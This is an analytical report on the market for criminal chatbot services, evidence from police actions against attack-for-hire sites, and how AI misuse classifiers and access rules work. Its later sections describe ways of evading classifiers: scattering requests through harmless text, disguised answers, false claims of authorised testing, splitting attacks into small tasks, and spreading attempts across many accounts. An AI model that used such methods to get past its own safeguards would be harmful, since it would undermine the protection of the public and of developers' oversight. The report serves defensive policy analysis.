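Criminal chatbot services probably have between about a thousand and a few tens of thousands of paying customers. That total doesn't show which defenses would prevent the most harm, because that depends mainly on how much AI raises the chance of a rare catastrophe, which nobody has measured well. The evidence on how to deter ordinary customers is better. When police acted against websites that sell attacks on other people's internet connections, the number of attacks often fell by 20 to 40 percent but recovered within about three months at most.

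### Why good tools rarely reach an open market

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained why bad used cars, or "lemons", can drive good ones off the market. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls, and buyers then offer even less.

A simple example shows that hidden quality can stop all sales. Suppose quality q is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a seller accepts any price above q, and a buyer would pay up to 1.5q. If buyers could see the quality, everything would sell. When they can't, sellers offer only goods of quality p or less at price p, and these average p/2. Buyers will then pay at most 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, which is less than p at any price, so nothing sells.

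In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio applied this theory to chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers and hacking tools. Sellers asked $0.50 to $12 for each card number, even when the account behind it held thousands of dollars. Anyone who could turn such a card into cash would do so instead of selling it, so the cards on offer were probably fakes or ones the seller couldn't use.

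Sellers who cheat raise the average cost of getting a working product. In one of Herley and Florêncio's examples, a card costs $3.50, a genuine one yields $35 of fraud, and buyers want to double their money. A card must then return $7 on average, which means 80% of the cards are fake. They chose these numbers as an illustration, and none of the studies they reviewed had observed a completed sale. In a small sample of criminal chatbots, Lin and colleagues paid for at least ten services and three never delivered, which would make the real cost of a working $50 subscription about $71.

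Criminals who already trust each other can avoid this tax. Herley and Florêncio therefore expect two tiers: organised groups that keep their valuable tools and contacts to themselves, and an open market of newcomers, people selling things they can't use, and people who come to cheat the others.

Selling a private jailbreak widely makes it stop working sooner, because publicity helps developers block it. The same happens with a stolen payment card sold to several people. Someone with a reliable jailbreak for one of the best models can usually do better by keeping it, sharing it with partners or claiming a reward from the developer than by selling it widely.

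The theory fits wrappers less well. Hundreds of people can use the same wrapper, and its owner may earn more from subscriptions than from committing crimes with it. A monthly subscriber also quickly finds out whether the product works and can stop paying if it doesn't. A $35 subscription is therefore less suspicious than a 50-cent card, but a one-off payment for lifetime access is nearly as suspicious, because the buyer pays in full before finding out whether the product works.

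### Crime as routine work

Much of cybercrime resembles running a small internet business. Hughes and colleagues describe operations in which a few low-paid employees with almost no technical skill run tools that other people made. A lot of the work is administration, customer service, and getting the money out.

Anderson and colleagues model the growth of a criminal business in six parts: the conditions that make it possible, the barriers to entry, the ways to grow, the bottlenecks, the weakness of defenders, and the point at which competition stops growth. A chatbot that writes good phishing emails lowers a barrier to entry. But if the bottleneck is finding people to launder the proceeds, sending twice as many emails won't bring in twice as much money. Each fraudster may also earn less if more of them compete for the same victims. The number of people buying AI for fraud can therefore grow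 much faster than the losses from fraud.

Attack-for-hire sites are the best-studied example of such a business. For $10 to $20 a month, their customers can flood a website or somebody's home connection with traffic until it stops working. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured what happened when police intervened in this market. In slides on the same research, Collier and colleagues call the market vulnerable and recommend targeting the people who manage its servers. These people have middling technical skills and do tedious, low-status work. If they can find an easier job, a bit more trouble may be enough to make them quit.

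### How many people pay for criminal chatbots

The leaked service that Positive Technologies studied had about 200 paying customers among 4,000 registrations, or 5%. If the same share of the 19,000 users in the alleged WormGPT leak paid, that site had about 950 customers.

Both figures could be far off, since the 5% comes from one poor product and the 19,000 comes from the person who posted the file. At a conversion rate of 2%, the site would have 380 paying customers, and at 10% it would have 1,900.

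Estimating the whole market requires another guess. Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI products named on forums in the first half of 2025, but only six came up more than twice. If six services have 200 customers each, the total is 1,200. If all 27 have 950 each, it is about 26,000. The lower end is more plausible, because many of the names belong to scams or to products that soon disappeared. The estimate could be too low because forum discussions can miss services that sell mainly on Telegram, or too high because someone who subscribes to two services counts twice.

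Usage gives a different impression of a service's size. Kriminal's seller reports 18,400 messages, which would be worth about $1,840 at an assumed 10 cents each. That assumption isn't far from Kriminal's own prices, since its cheapest paid plan works out at about 6.5 cents a message. The 18,400 messages would use up only 92 of those monthly plans.

This estimate could be too high or too low. The seller may have inflated the counts, or may have left out requests that customers send through coding tools. A single message can also start a long programming task that costs dollars to run. Subscribers pay whether or not they use the service, so $1,840 is not an estimate of Kriminal's income. It is an even worse guide to harm, because a fraudster might earn thousands of dollars from one good message.

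### Customers of earlier crime services

Customer records that police seized from several older crime services show how large such a business can get when the product works. LabHost, which opened in 2021, sold ready-made phishing sites that imitated banks, postal services and other trusted organisations. The Metropolitan Police's *Law enforcement infiltrates fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide* announced LabHost's closure in April 2024. iSpoof let fraudsters call or text people from a false number.

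| Service | Accounts or users | Paying customers | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot service in the Positive Technologies study | Over 4,000 | About 200 | Unknown |
| LabHost | About 10,000 | 2,000 | $1,173,000 |
| iSpoof | 59,000 | Unknown | About £3.2 million |
| vDOS, an attack-for-hire site | Tens of thousands | Unknown | Reportedly over $600,000 in two years |
| NightmareStresser, an attack-for-hire site | Over 550,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

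LabHost had about ten times as many paying customers as the chatbot service. Europol gave the figure of 10,000 users, according to The Record's *Phishing-as-a-service platform LabHost shut down in global operation*, and the Metropolitan Police gave the figure of 2,000 subscribers. Together, these figures suggest that 20% of users paid. At that rate, the WormGPT site would have 3,800 paying customers instead of 950. But the police figure is for the start of 2024, and Europol may have counted everyone who had ever used LabHost.

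LabHost's customers used what they bought. They created more than 40,000 fraudulent sites, or about 20 per subscriber, and the service collected 480,000 card numbers, or about 240 per subscriber. LabHost earned about $590 per subscriber on average, roughly the price of two months of its plan for targeting victims worldwide, which cost £200 to £300 a month. It is a counterexample to the theory that open criminal markets fill with useless products. Nobody has published comparable evidence of harm by the customers of a criminal chatbot service.

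iSpoof shows how little the number of accounts reveals about serious customers. The CPS, the public prosecutor in England and Wales, put its subscription income at about £3.2 million, which is only £54 per account. Police Professional's *More than 140 arrests in biggest ever UK-led fraud operation* reports that investigators first went after users in the UK and those who had spent at least £100. If paying customers spent £100 each on average, about 32,000 accounts had paid. If they spent £500 each, only 6,400 had. Either way, a cheap service did a lot of damage. According to WiredGov, victims reported losses of around £48 million, about 15 times what iSpoof earned.

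Many accounts on attack-for-hire sites probably did little or nothing. In April 2026, investigators from 21 countries used seized databases with more than 3 million accounts to send over 75,000 warnings, or about one for every 40 accounts, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that one site had 550,000 users. Court documents link that site to hundreds of attacks since 2022, though they may cover only a fraction of the attacks.

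### Calculating the harm a defense prevents

The number of attackers is only one of six quantities needed to estimate what a defense is worth. For one group of attackers, the harm it prevents in a year is

N × a × u × L × b × (1 − s)

where

- N is the number of people who try,
- a is the number of attempts each makes in a year,
- u is the uplift, here the chance of success that the model adds to each attempt,
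- L is the loss from one success,
- b is the share of attempts that the defense blocks,
- s is displacement, the share of blocked attackers who get equivalent help elsewhere.

The product N × a × u is the number of extra successes that AI causes in a year. Multiplying by L converts this to money, and multiplying by the last two terms gives the part that the defense prevents. Here u must measure the model's advantage over non-AI tools. If it measured the advantage over a free uncensored model, it would already account for displacement, and multiplying by (1 − s) would subtract it twice.

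The values below are invented to show how the formula works.

| | Fraud | Mass casualties |
|---|---|---|
| People who try (N) | 10,000 | 5 |
| Attempts per person per year (a) | 50 | 0.2 |
| Added chance of success (u) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Loss per success (L) | $1,000 | $100 billion |
| Share blocked (b) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share displaced (s) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Harm prevented per year | $50,000 | $63 million |

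For fraud, 10,000 people make 500,000 attempts, and AI adds 500 successes that cause $500,000 in losses. The defense blocks half of these, but four out of five blocked fraudsters get the same help from another model, so it prevents $50,000 in losses. For mass casualties, five people make one attempt a year in total. AI raises its chance of success by one in a thousand, which adds an expected loss of $100 million, and the defense prevents $63 million of that.

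On these numbers, the defense against mass casualties is worth more than 1,000 times as much as the defense against fraud, even though the group of attackers is 2,000 times smaller. But if AI adds only a one-in-a-million chance of success, the value of the defense against mass casualties falls from $63 million to $63,000, slightly more than the figure for fraud. If that chance is below about 0.8 in a million, the defense against fraud is worth more.

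The tipping point also depends on the values assumed for fraud. If AI adds ten times as much to a fraudster's chance of success and only half of blocked fraudsters find equivalent help, the defense against fraud prevents $1.25 million of losses a year. The mass-casualty defense then matches it only if u is at least one in 50,000.

No experiment so far can distinguish between these values. Suppose nobody could make a biological weapon without AI and one person in a thousand could with it. A trial would need about 3,000 people using AI to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If the true figure were one in a million, it would need about 3 million people. The largest laboratory trial gave AI to 77 beginners and tested only some of the steps. Counting real attacks doesn't help either, because with the values in the table, the defense would prevent about one attack every 1,600 years.

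N, a and L are also uncertain for mass casualties. A loss of $100 billion could represent 10,000 deaths at $10 million each, but a pandemic could kill far more people. Still, a better count of chatbot customers would hardly change the ranking, because twice as many fraudsters would only double the value of the fraud defense, while plausible values of u for mass casualties differ by a factor of 1,000 or more. Better measurements of uplift, even rough ones, would therefore help more.

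The formula also leaves out costs that arise whether or not an attempt succeeds. Herley and Florêncio cite a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,731.88. Internet companies still had to handle and filter the messages, and recipients lost time on them. Unsuccessful criminals may cause most of these costs because there are so many of them. Including these costs makes low-skill buyers matter more than they would based on the $50,000 alone, but only to the extent that AI increases the number of attempts.

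### What happened when police acted against attack-for-hire sites

For a 2019 study, Collier's team used decoy machines to count attacks that bounce traffic off other people's computers, a method attack-for-hire sites often use. They used a statistical model to predict weekly attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year, then measured how far the actual number fell below the prediction. For example, after the FBI arrested three operators and seized 15 domains in December 2018, the model's coefficient was −0.393, which means attacks were at e^(−0.393), or about 68%, of the expected number.

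The results below come from that study, except for the last two, which come from Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closed its attack-for-hire section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| UK court sentenced a man linked to vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police took down the site Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
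| US court sentenced one of the makers of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI arrested operators and seized 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seized 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seized 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | None |

These studies had no control group, and for the first five rows the researchers looked for unusual dips and then matched them to events. With so many police actions, some matches could be coincidences. Other court cases had no visible effect. But differences between countries are some evidence that the actions caused the dips. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled, probably in revenge.

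Two other groups of researchers reached compatible results. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used traffic records from internet providers and also found only a temporary reduction after the FBI's action in December 2018. Vu's team used four datasets to measure the effect of the December 2022 seizures. After allowing for trend and season, it estimated falls of about 39% and 43% in two networks of decoys, but only 16% in comparable attacks on a security company's customers and 13% in the sites' own figures. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so these estimates may be too high.

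The 2022 seizures hurt the sites more than they reduced the attacks. About half of the 48 sites never came back. One operator offered the site's source code for sale, and another looked for freelance programming work. The other sites returned under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits. Attacks recovered anyway, because the two largest sites had escaped both rounds of seizures and small new ones opened. All 11 sites that police seized in May 2023 returned, which suggests that the operators who were easiest to discourage had already left.

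### Warnings and inconvenience

The cheapest intervention may have been one of the most effective. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for attack-for-hire sites that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK targets then stopped growing, while attacks on US targets grew faster than before. On a common index, the slope of the UK trend fell from 3.2 to −0.1, and the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. This comparison is stronger evidence than most of the takedowns provide, because attackers in the two countries use many of the same sites and forums, but only those in the UK saw the adverts.

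The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. In Collier and colleagues' data, attacks on the UK spiked and began to grow again about two months after the adverts ended, although they called the reduction lasting. Vu and colleagues say that the effect disappeared shortly after the campaign and that similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. Adverts may need to run continuously to keep working.

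A small inconvenience can also drive away many customers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to attack-for-hire sites, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had used PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. Bitcoin was available to all of them. Some of the other 89% may have gone to a competitor, and vDOS probably stayed profitable.

Most customers were probably not committed criminals. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies that hide a visitor's location, and none came through Tor, which many criminals use to stay anonymous. About three quarters of the IP addresses that visited one seized site never visited another. This doesn't show that those visitors gave up, because they may have found a site that was still open. *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, describes typical customers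 as young and inexperienced.

By 2026, police had combined these methods. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports that the international campaign now includes search ads aimed at young people, the removal of more than 100 links from search results, and warnings posted on the blockchains customers use to pay. No study has yet measured the effect. Sites still come back, as NightmareStresser did after police seized one of its domains in 2022.

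### Whether the same would happen with jailbreaks

Like customers of attack-for-hire sites, many customers of cheap wrappers are inexperienced, pay little and depend on someone else's technical work. Both markets also rely on a few suppliers. Ten suppliers handled 97% of the automated requests to seized attack-for-hire sites. Many of those requests probably came from smaller sites reselling the service. Most known wrappers depend on a few AI companies. Added friction would therefore probably drive some wrapper customers away, at least for a while.

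Displacement is probably higher for jailbreaks, though, because someone who wants a phishing email can use a free uncensored model, while someone who wants to knock a rival offline needs access to machines that can send the traffic. But an AI company can keep its defenses running all year, unlike a one-time takedown, after which the market recovers.

Friction may also fail to deter people who hope to make a living from crime. Herley and Florêncio compare unsuccessful online criminals to junior drug dealers, who accept low pay and high risk for a small chance of a large reward. Herley and Florêncio suggest telling aspiring criminals how little most online criminals earn, because exaggerated reports of easy money attract newcomers. Publicity about WormGPT may similarly have brought its imitators some of their customers.

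The attacks that remain after a crackdown may be the more serious ones. *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that attacks of the kind these sites sell may be declining, partly because of the police, but that the remaining ones are becoming more intense as attackers use huge networks of hijacked machines and cloud servers. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, friction will mostly remove casual users, and counting blocked requests or lost customers will overstate how much harm it prevents.

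## How classifiers and access rules work against each group of attackers

Misuse classifiers now take little enough compute to run on every conversation, and they are hard to get past on the subjects they cover. At Anthropic, whose system is the best documented, those subjects are mainly weapons of mass destruction and, since June 2026, hacking. Classifiers do much less to stop scammers, whose requests look ordinary, or attackers who can get the same help from another model. Closing accounts, checking identities and shutting down resellers can work better against some of these people.

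### Training a classifier from written rules

A developer can't collect many real examples of people asking for help with a nerve agent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic makes its own. Staff write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, permit explanations of school chemistry and prohibit help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes questions and answers of both kinds, allowed and blocked. Software translates and rewords them and adds known jailbreaks, and the classifier learns from the results. When a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and repeat the process.

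The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each word or piece of a word, the second classifier estimated how likely the whole answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

Sharma and colleagues worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only sometimes isn't much use. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal one and offered up to $15,000. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got ten answers that were even half as detailed as an unrestricted model's, though some extracted harmful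 information. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it.

The system those people attacked also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. In an automated test, it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model on its own. The 3,000 hours of human effort therefore tested a stricter system than the one Anthropic could practically run.

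### Cheap checks first, costly ones second

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text so that the first classifier missed it, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the second classifier missed it. Such attacks made the model less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not reassured by this, because the large difference between the two attacks suggested that someone could find one that reduced accuracy less. Zhu and colleagues' results with newer models suggest they were right.

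Anthropic's replacement reads the answer together with the prompt, which makes a disguise easier to recognise. Doing this for every exchange cost 50% more than the old design, so Anthropic put a much cheaper check in front of it. This check is a probe, which uses numbers that the main model has to calculate anyway. In its simplest form, it computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

after each piece of text. Here x is the list of the model's internal numbers at that point, w is a list of weights learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For one model with 27 billion parameters, this would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages recent scores so that one odd word doesn't set it off.

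If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. This happened in about 5.5% of exchanges. The combination works better than either check alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

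| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer read separately (2025) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

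The clearest result is that the newest design needs less computing. If the 2025 design still added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, the newest one would add less than 1%.

The improvement in security is less certain. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the newest design in about 1,700 hours. But experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the design before it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

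Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The fairer comparison is with the 0.073% in their own table, which makes the improvement much smaller. The new rate is low, at one exchange in 2,000, but if only 100 exchanges in a million are real attempts to get help with a weapon, at least four in five blocks will be mistakes.

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage checks only whether a conversation is about biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic check is probably harder to evade, but it sends many students' homework questions to the second stage.

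### What Claude Fable 5 blocks

Anthropic built its first classifiers for weapons of mass destruction because it feared that models would give non-experts the abilities of experts. It added broad protection against hacking in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. Both releases use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

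Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 sends the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying Fable 5's abilities. A user whose request the classifier flags by mistake can still get an answer, so mistakes do less harm and Anthropic can tolerate more of them.

For hacking, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

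| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, avoiding detection, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test security), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
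| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

Anthropic blocks some harmless requests as a precaution. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin limits what a weak jailbreak can do, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches help that was probably harmless anyway.

These classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless the scheme involves malware or other hacking. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the excluded activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't say how it treats fraud.

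The biology rules were even broader at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. Staff then consulted experts, rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology conversations went to a weaker model from 7 August, mostly because fewer health and school questions did. Work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to the weaker model.

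### The US order of 12 June 2026

The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5 became public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI companies to consider whether they need nationality checks. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

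Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and even its small model Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. On the day of the order, Anthropic also said that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wanted to get its product back on sale, so its account isn't neutral. But Amazon and the government knew what the report contained and could have checked the comparison with weaker models, and the government lifted the controls.

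Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws, so someone using the method to attack a company would have lost very little. The classifier also interrupts routine programming more often, because it flags more harmless requests.

Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks, so that such disputes are easier to settle. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however it scores on the other three criteria. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw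 in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would rate zero today, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

The scale accounts for displacement by not counting help that an attacker can get elsewhere. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably rate zero. So would one that thousands of small-time hackers used every day, if a free model could do the same work.

### The release pause of November 2026

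In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the quoted passage, Amodei doesn't specify which kinds of misuse the classifiers handled badly.

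The release pause is due to last until the classifiers improve. Johnson's article describes it as a six-week delay, but that figure comes from a separate decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Neither decision withdrew the models that customers were already using.

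A classifier that is good enough for one model can be too weak for a more capable one, because each attack that gets through does more harm. Suppose a classifier stops 90% of attempts, and a new model adds ten times as much to an attacker's chance of success. The classifier then has to stop 99% to keep the expected harm the same.

### What works on each group

Classifiers stop many curious users, and those who get through usually do little harm. A curious user who gives up on Claude can download an uncensored model and will probably do no harm with it. These users matter mainly because they publish the jailbreaks they find, which everyone else can then use for free. Rewarding them for reporting jailbreaks may therefore work better than banning them. Anthropic now invites security researchers to use HackerOne to report jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking.

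Companies need two different policies for people who want sexual content. Blocking legal stories about invented adults prevents little harm and leads to many jailbreak attempts, which investigators then have to separate from serious ones. Sexual images of children and fake nudes of real people are a much better target for a classifier. No one has an innocent reason to ask for sexual images of children, and the system can check the finished picture as well as the prompt. But the users in Microsoft's Storm-2139 case got past a filter for sexual content by repeatedly rewording their prompts. A review of the whole account is more likely to catch this, because few innocent users would trigger the same filter dozens of times. Some of the people a company stops will move to websites with weaker safeguards or run an image model at home.

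Against low-skill criminals, a classifier works best on malware. Fable 5 is supposed to refuse to write, improve or debug malware, and to refuse help with phishing that delivers it. An ordinary scam email contains very little that a classifier can detect. Closing the accounts behind a wrapper can do more, especially if the company shares the wrapper's hidden prompt with its competitors so that the operator can't simply switch suppliers. Many of the wrapper's customers can then use a free model or a ready-made script, though experience with attack-for-hire sites suggests that some will stop.

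Professional criminals have used cover stories. One extortionist told Claude Code that the break-ins were authorised security tests. That story should no longer help with Fable 5, which is supposed to block penetration testing whatever the user claims. Splitting an attack into small tasks may still work, because Fable 5 allows tasks such as debugging and network administration. The attack may become visible only when someone reviews weeks of activity together.

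Such a review requires stored conversations, which many business customers don't want an AI company to keep. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data retention policy* reports that Anthropic's storage rules for Fable 5 deterred some customers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let customers keep the data in their own cloud, where Anthropic's systems can still check it for misuse, and OpenAI introduced a similar policy. This should help against a criminal who has stolen a company's account, but only if the company leaves record-keeping switched on and the records intact.

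Professionals stopped by these measures can look for a vetted account or use an open model that is four to seven months behind in hacking ability. The delay has some value, because defenders can use the better model to find and fix flaws first.

State-backed groups can keep trying after many failures. The one serious jailbreak of Anthropic's newest classifier design took 30 hours to find, which is less than a week's work for one person. A developer would probably notice many failed attempts from one account, but a state can spread them over hundreds of accounts. Regional bans and identity checks make access somewhat harder, but resellers help buyers get around both. A group that does lose access can run an open model on its own or hacked servers. Sharing what investigators learn may help more than these barriers, because it lets victims and other companies react even after an attacker has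 moved. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

Classifiers probably work best against a beginner who wants to cause mass casualties. This person needs correct answers to many questions, most of which innocent people rarely ask, and can't tell when a jailbroken model is wrong.

An expert in a weapons programme is harder to stop because the work can look like ordinary research, as the orthopoxvirus application did. Who is involved can be more informative than what the research looks like, as with the chikungunya work, which a military institute was to host. But the platform behind the orthopoxvirus application moved its sensitive questions to more permissive models, so one company's biology classifier protects much less when its competitors don't have a good one.

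### The cost to security researchers and biologists

The strictest rules restrict people who do legitimate work with dangerous subjects. A security tester can't use Fable 5 to write an exploit, even for a client who asked for one. This can make everyone less safe, because testers find flaws so that companies can fix them. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find and responsibly disclose flaws, so it tries to allow searches for flaws that other models could find.

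Biologists have lost more. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash among AI researchers when they learned that a model promoted for drug discovery would pass some biology and chemistry questions to an older model. The classifier can't easily tell research on medicines from research on poisons, because the same work may lead to either. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic parts of snake venom, so early work on it would have resembled research on a toxin.

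Vetted access is meant to solve this by judging the person as well as the request. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company is setting up a programme with the US government to let life scientists use Mythos-class models. It says enrolment has begun. Everyone else in biology and chemistry has to use weaker models for professional work.

Such programmes favour researchers whom a company can easily check, such as those at well-known universities. A small laboratory or an independent security tester may wait longer or never qualify. Vetted accounts are also worth stealing or reselling, as the forum trade in them shows. The company therefore has to keep watching each account for sudden changes in use.

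A programme run with one government can also shut out foreign researchers who have done nothing wrong. In June, Anthropic had to shut out all its customers because it couldn't check their nationality. Better checks would have let American users stay, but foreign researchers would still have lost access.

### Rare catastrophes or everyday crime

Computing cost is no longer a strong reason to cover only a few harms. Skilled staff and wrongful refusals are tighter limits. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on hacking safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch, partly by taking people off other work. Wrongful refusals also add up with each classifier. If ten classifiers each blocked a different 0.05% of ordinary traffic, together they would block 0.5%, more than the 0.38% that Cunningham and colleagues say made the 2025 system hard to deploy.

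Anthropic has used most of this capacity on rare, catastrophic misuse. The best argument for this is that ordinary criminals have good substitutes. If one company's model refuses to write a phishing email, the scammer will usually switch to another model. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may have no equally good alternative, and a single success could kill more people than years of fraud.

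People who would put everyday crime first can answer that nobody has shown how much AI raises the chance of such an attack, whereas fraud has victims every day. In the largest laboratory trial, beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than beginners without it. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 could significantly help a weapon maker is based on its own capability assessments.

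The trial, however, used models from mid-2025 and was too small to detect a modest but dangerous effect. Fable 5 is much more capable than those models, and Anthropic says it outperforms experts on some complex biology tasks. Waiting for a real attack to settle the question would also mean accepting severe harm. These are good reasons for precaution, but they don't show how much precaution is needed.

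The strongest argument for working on everyday crime is that inconvenience may discourage many people who misuse chatbots, as it did the attack-for-hire customers who didn't switch to Bitcoin when they could no longer use PayPal. This seems especially likely for sexual images. Grok required no setup, and some of the people who made sexualised pictures with it would surely not have installed an image model to do the same thing.

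For fraud, this argument supports account reviews more than classifiers. A classifier strict enough to stop the dating studio that used Claude to pose as thousands of people would also have blocked ordinary companion chatbots. An account review could have caught the studio from its message volume and shared instructions. Account reviews need staff, but they don't cause one in every thousand business emails to be wrongly refused.

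Child abuse images are an exception to the usual argument for putting catastrophes first, which relies partly on ordinary crime being hard to tell from legitimate use. Scam emails are hard to tell from legitimate ones, but few legitimate requests resemble a request for these images, just as few resemble a request for help with a biological weapon. A strict classifier would therefore block few legitimate users. Offenders can still use uncensored image models, but each one who doesn't bother to switch will make fewer images of real children.

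The November pause can support either side. If Anthropic's classifiers weren't ready for its next models even after it had concentrated on a few subjects, assigning the same staff to more harms could leave poor protection against the worst ones. But the pause shows that a company can delay a model when its safeguards are too weak, instead of taking staff off work against everyday crime to meet a launch date.
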